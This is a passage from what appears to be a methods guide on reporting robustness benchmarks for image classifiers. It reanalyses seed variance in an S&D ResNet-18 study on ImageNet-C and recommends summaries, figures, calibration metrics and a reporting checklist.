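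Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with S&D from eight seeds and reported "minimal variance in both clean and corrupted accuracy". The table lists their runs in order of accuracy on ImageNet-C, in per cent. ImageNetV2-C applies the same 15 corruption types to the newer photographs in ImageNetV2.

| Run | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 68.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
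| ImageNet-C | 34.2 | 34.9 | 35.0 | 35.1 | 35.3 | 35.4 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNetV2-C | 25.8 | 26.3 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 27.0 | 28.9 | 24.4 |

The variation is "minimal" on clean images, where the standard deviation across runs is 0.14 points. On ImageNet-C it is 1.0 point, seven times as large, even though each score is an average over many conditions. The best and worst runs there are 3.4 points apart, which is more than the average gain over the baseline (2.5 points). Those two runs have the same clean accuracy, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the difference.

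Sampling error can't explain the differences between the runs, because the runs rank in the same order on ImageNetV2-C, which uses different photographs, apart from one tie.

The baseline is the weak point because Yang and colleagues don't state how many runs its 32.9% represents. The same figure appears in all the paper's ResNet-18 comparisons. Suppose it is one run. If S&D made no difference, the baseline would be one of nine equivalent runs and would come last by chance one time in nine. If the scores follow a bell curve and the baseline varies as much as S&D does, the 95% interval for the average gain is about 0 to 5 points.

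The baseline may vary more or less than that. Jordan compared two changes to a CIFAR-10 recipe that both lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%. Removing data augmentation produced 3.5 times as much variance between runs as removing 80% of the training images. The spread between runs of one recipe is therefore a poor substitute for another's, even when their average accuracies are equal.

Other results in the paper are stronger evidence for S&D. Yang and colleagues tested 28 combinations of convolutional network and training method with and without S&D, and it lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C in all 28. Variation between random seeds is unlikely to explain such a consistent result. On ImageNet-C-bar, the benchmark that Mintun and colleagues built from less familiar corruptions, S&D lowered the error in 16 cases, raised it in ten and left it unchanged in two. The gains may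 be less consistent there because S&D selects its filters using noise and contrast, which are also among the corruption types in ImageNet-C.

Results on real weather are also mixed. On street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, S&D raised the average score of four segmentation networks and lowered that of two. The change was 0.3 points or less for four of the six networks.

The spread across seeds also limits what we can conclude from the paper's smaller comparisons. Yang and colleagues chose among six ways to rearrange the copied filters, whose accuracies on ImageNet-C were between 34.9% and 35.6%. If each figure comes from one run, those differences are too small to rank the options, given a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

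The data support a claim like this:

> In eight training runs, ResNet-18 with S&D averaged 35.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C (standard deviation 1.0 point, range 34.2–37.6%). All eight runs beat the one baseline result of 32.9%, but the baseline's variation between runs is unknown, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Clean accuracy fell from 69.2% to an average of about 68.4%. S&D lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C for all 28 combinations of network and training method tested, but it did so for only 16 of them on ImageNet-C-bar, which has less familiar corruptions.

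### Figures that keep corruption types and runs apart

The main figure should plot accuracy against severity, with one thin line per corruption type. Separate panels for noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions keep the fifteen lines legible. Each line shows the mean over runs, with small points around it for the individual runs, so readers can see the spread across corruption types in the distance between lines and the spread across runs in the scatter around each line. A thicker line can show the median across types, and a label at each severity can name the worst type, which may change as severity increases.

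A second figure should have one row per corruption type, showing the paired difference between the two methods' average results with a confidence interval over runs. Yang and colleagues published enough detail to calculate these differences for a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe, but without repeated runs, so the intervals can't be calculated. The table shows how S&D changed the model's corruption error, averaged over the five severities. Negative numbers are improvements.

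| Group | Change in corruption error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian −10.5, shot −11.2, impulse −11.3 |
| Blur | Defocus −2.4, frosted glass −7.4, motion −4.8, zoom −0.8 |
| Weather | Snow +2.4, frost −3.8, fog +3.7, brightness +3.8 |
| Digital | Contrast −0.4, elastic stretching −4.0, pixelation −26.0, JPEG compression −1.7 |

The mean change is −5.0 points and the median is −3.8. Without pixelation, the mean would be −3.5. Results on snow, fog and brightness got worse, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and this matters more than the average to someone choosing a network for a camera on a foggy road. The report should therefore give the worst change next to the median. Because each cell has only one result, some of the smaller changes may just be differences between runs.

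### Summaries across types and runs

When there are too many results to show individually, the choice of summary matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem in research on programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. Papers in that field usually reported a mean or median over dozens of games, from three to ten runs. The researchers ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of those runs to see how much results like the published ones would vary. They found that comparing medians reliably took roughly 50 to 100 runs.

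They recommend the interquartile mean instead. To compute it, a tester pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the eight S&D runs on ImageNet-C, this leaves 35.0, 35.1, 35.3 and 35.4%, with a mean of 35.2%. The interquartile mean varies less from one set of runs to another than the median because it uses more of the data, and one extreme score can't dominate it.

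The interquartile mean's protection against outliers is important for game scores, which have no upper limit. Agarwal and colleagues mention two algorithms that scored more than 50 times the human level on a single game. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so high outliers are less of a problem in a severity sweep, and the low scores that trimming removes are often the ones that matter. With 16 corruption types and five runs there are 80 scores, and the interquartile mean ignores the lowest 20. If all 20 came from the same four types, accuracy on those types could drop to zero without changing the result.

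Trimming can favour the more dangerous model. The two networks compared earlier had the same average accuracy in fog, but as severity increased, the first scored 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50%, while the second scored 90, 89, 88, 60 and 23%. Leaving out the best and worst severities gives averages of 70% for the first and 79% for the second, because it removes the second network's drop to 23%. An interquartile mean is reasonable for describing typical performance, but a claim about safety has to include the worst conditions and any failed runs.

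The optimality gap, from the same paper, is more suitable for that purpose. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a chosen target, with any score above the target counted as a shortfall of zero. If an application needs 60% accuracy, the first network's gap is 2 points and the second's is 7.4 points. The tester should choose the target based on the application's needs, before seeing the results.

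A performance profile avoids choosing a single summary. For M corruption types and N runs, it plots

F(τ) = (1/MN) Σ [x_mn > τ]

against the threshold τ, where x_mn is the score on type *m* in run *n* and the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. F(60%), for example, is the share of scores above 60%. The profile can reveal what a box plot hides. Two invented networks in the section on box plots had identical boxes, although one had evenly spread accuracies and the other had a gap between 46% and 74%. As the threshold rises from 46% to 73%, the first network's profile falls from 69% to 31%, while the second's stays flat at 50%. But a profile does not identify the corruption types, so it can't replace the plot of paired differences.

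Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap to put an interval around any of these summaries. They resample the runs with replacement separately within each game, so that every game keeps the same weight, then recalculate the summary. They repeat the process many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm and found that it worked well with ten runs per game but gave intervals that were too narrow with three.

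The game-playing programs were trained separately on each game, so their scores on different games were independent. In a severity sweep, one trained network produces all the results of a run, and a good run may do well on many corruption types at once. The tester should therefore resample whole runs. Resampling each corruption type separately would treat related results as independent and usually make the interval too narrow. Even with whole runs, a bootstrap interval for the mean of five runs is more than a third shorter than the confidence interval in the first table. It is simpler and safer to calculate each run's average and apply the formula from that table to the five averages.

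### Reporting calibration

ECE alone does not support a claim of good calibration. A report should give it with accuracy, mean confidence and the Brier score, as well as the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get from the same number of images and bins. For the overconfident example model from the section on calibration, tested on 10,000 images with 15 equal-sized bins, the entries would be:

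| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | ECE if calibrated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93% | 95% | 0.02 | about 0.007 | 0.135 |
| Severity 5 | 55% | 80% | 0.25 | about 0.012 | 0.744 |

The report should state the binning rule and whether the Brier score is divided by the number of classes. It should also give the ECE of every run, because ECE can vary between runs even when accuracy is stable. The S&D evaluation measured only accuracy and error, so it doesn't support any conclusion about calibration.

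### Wording that fits the evidence

The next table matches claims to evidence. The numbers are invented, but the interval in the first row is based on an assumed standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs, the same as for S&D.

| Subject | Wording for weak evidence | Wording for strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | "In one run each, B scored 2.5 points higher than A on ImageNet-C." | "Over five runs each, B averaged 2.5 points more than A on ImageNet-C (95% interval 1.0 to 4.0)." |
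| Worst case | "The lowest accuracy in our one run was 9%, under contrast at severity 5." | "In 30 runs, accuracy never fell below 8% in any of the 75 conditions." |
| Calibration | "B had a lower ECE at severity 5 in one run." | "B had a lower ECE and a lower Brier score at severities 3 to 5 in all five pairs of runs." |
| Other corruptions | "We tested only the corruption types that we used to develop B." | "B also led on ten corruption types that we chose in advance and did not use to develop it." |

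A report that calls a model "robust" should always list what the model is robust to. If it calls results "stable across seeds", it should give a standard deviation or the individual results, because readers may disagree about what counts as stable.

### A short checklist

Some researchers doubt that rules about error bars help. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, notes that the statistics item in the NeurIPS checklist grew from one line in 2021 to a long paragraph in 2024, within a document of about 3,800 words. Recht thinks the original question is reasonable because the answer can show whether a result is stable, but sees no benefit in asking someone who has run the code ten times to justify assuming a normal distribution. For a test with 15 questions, Recht would rather look at the answers.

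*Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), a reply on a statistics blog, asks what the alternative is when readers can't tell what the error bars represent. *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), another post on the blog, says that checklists can be useful but that the NeurIPS version is absurdly detailed.

The S&D table supports parts of both positions. Yang and colleagues printed all eight results, which is more informative than any bar and requires no assumption about a bell curve. But they gave no number of runs for the baseline, and a reader can't recover it from the table. With up to about ten runs, it is best to print every value. A checklist for a severity sweep can then be short:

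1. For every spread, state what varies, how many values there are and what kind of bar it is.
2. Give the number of training runs for every method, including the baseline, and state what changed between runs.
3. Name the dataset version, corruption types and severities, and any corruptions used in training or tuning.
4. Give the number of test examples per condition and of random draws per corruption.
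5. Show results by corruption type and severity, with the worst condition next to the median.
6. Show the difference between methods within each corruption type, with an interval over runs.
7. With every ECE, report accuracy, mean confidence, the Brier score and the ECE expected of a calibrated model.
8. State which score and severities were chosen before the final test, and how many other comparisons were made.
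9. Report failed runs and unreadable answers, and how they were counted.
10. Publish a file with the result of every run in every condition.

The ninth item, how unreadable answers are counted, can change a score noticeably. Kang and colleagues treat these answers as missing when they estimate accuracy but as wrong when they test for significance, and report both versions if the conclusion depends on the choice. If a model answers 180 of 273 questions correctly and gives ten unreadable answers, its accuracy is 68.4% if those ten are treated as missing and 65.9% if they are counted as wrong.

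### Cost and readability

The most common objection to repeated runs is that they take too much computation. NeurIPS lists "too computationally expensive" as an example of a valid reason for leaving out error bars. Yang and colleagues measured 2,294 seconds for one pass of a ResNet-50 through the training images, so a standard 90-pass training run takes about 57 hours on their equipment, and four extra runs would take more than nine days.

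Dividing the same number of runs more evenly between the baseline and the new method can improve the comparison. With one baseline run and eight of the new method, the standard error of the difference is σ√(1/8 + 1), or 1.06σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With four baseline runs and five of the new method, it is σ√(1/5 + 1/4), or 0.67σ. If the two recipes were equivalent, the chance that every run of the new method would beat every baseline run is 1 in 126 with the more even split, compared with 1 in 9 with the original.

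Testers can also save computation by starting from one pretrained network and repeating only the last stage of training, fine-tuning, as D'Amour and colleagues did with BiT. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The observed standard deviations were 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger, and Jordan estimated true values of 0.21 and 2.08 after subtracting sampling error. Repeated fine-tuning can therefore reveal large differences between runs, but only those that arise in the last stage, so the report must state that all the runs share the same pretrained weights.

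Each repetition should also vary the order of the training images and the data split where possible, because Bouthillier and colleagues found that changing only the starting weights is less informative.

When testing takes most of the compute, as it can with a large language model, extra tests should go to the conditions whose results vary most. Suppose repeated tests have a standard deviation of 0.5 points in one condition and 2 points in another. With ten tests split equally, the average of the two conditions has a standard error of 0.46 points. Running two tests of the first condition and eight of the second reduces it to 0.40. The tester should choose the split from a pilot and fix it before the main test, since adding tests until the result looks good would bias the result. This saves little for image classifiers, because training them usually takes far more compute than testing them.

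If only one run is affordable, the report should limit its claims to that trained network.

Repeated training runs can measure more than sampling error in a severity sweep, which tests models on changed inputs. Jordan's results support attributing most variation between runs to sampling error for standard image classifiers on clean data, but not for the larger BERT model or for images unlike the training data. The eight S&D runs also kept their ImageNet-C order on new photographs, which sampling error alone would not explain. Evidence from clean images is therefore not a good reason to skip the repeated runs.

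Agarwal and colleagues point out that full tables can also be unreadable. Two methods, five runs, 75 conditions and three scores produce 2,250 numbers, which belong in a downloadable file. The main text needs only the two figures and a few summary rows. Agarwal and colleagues released all their individual runs and urge others to do the same. Krishnan and Tickoo's later analysis of the 2019 benchmark relied on published files of this kind.
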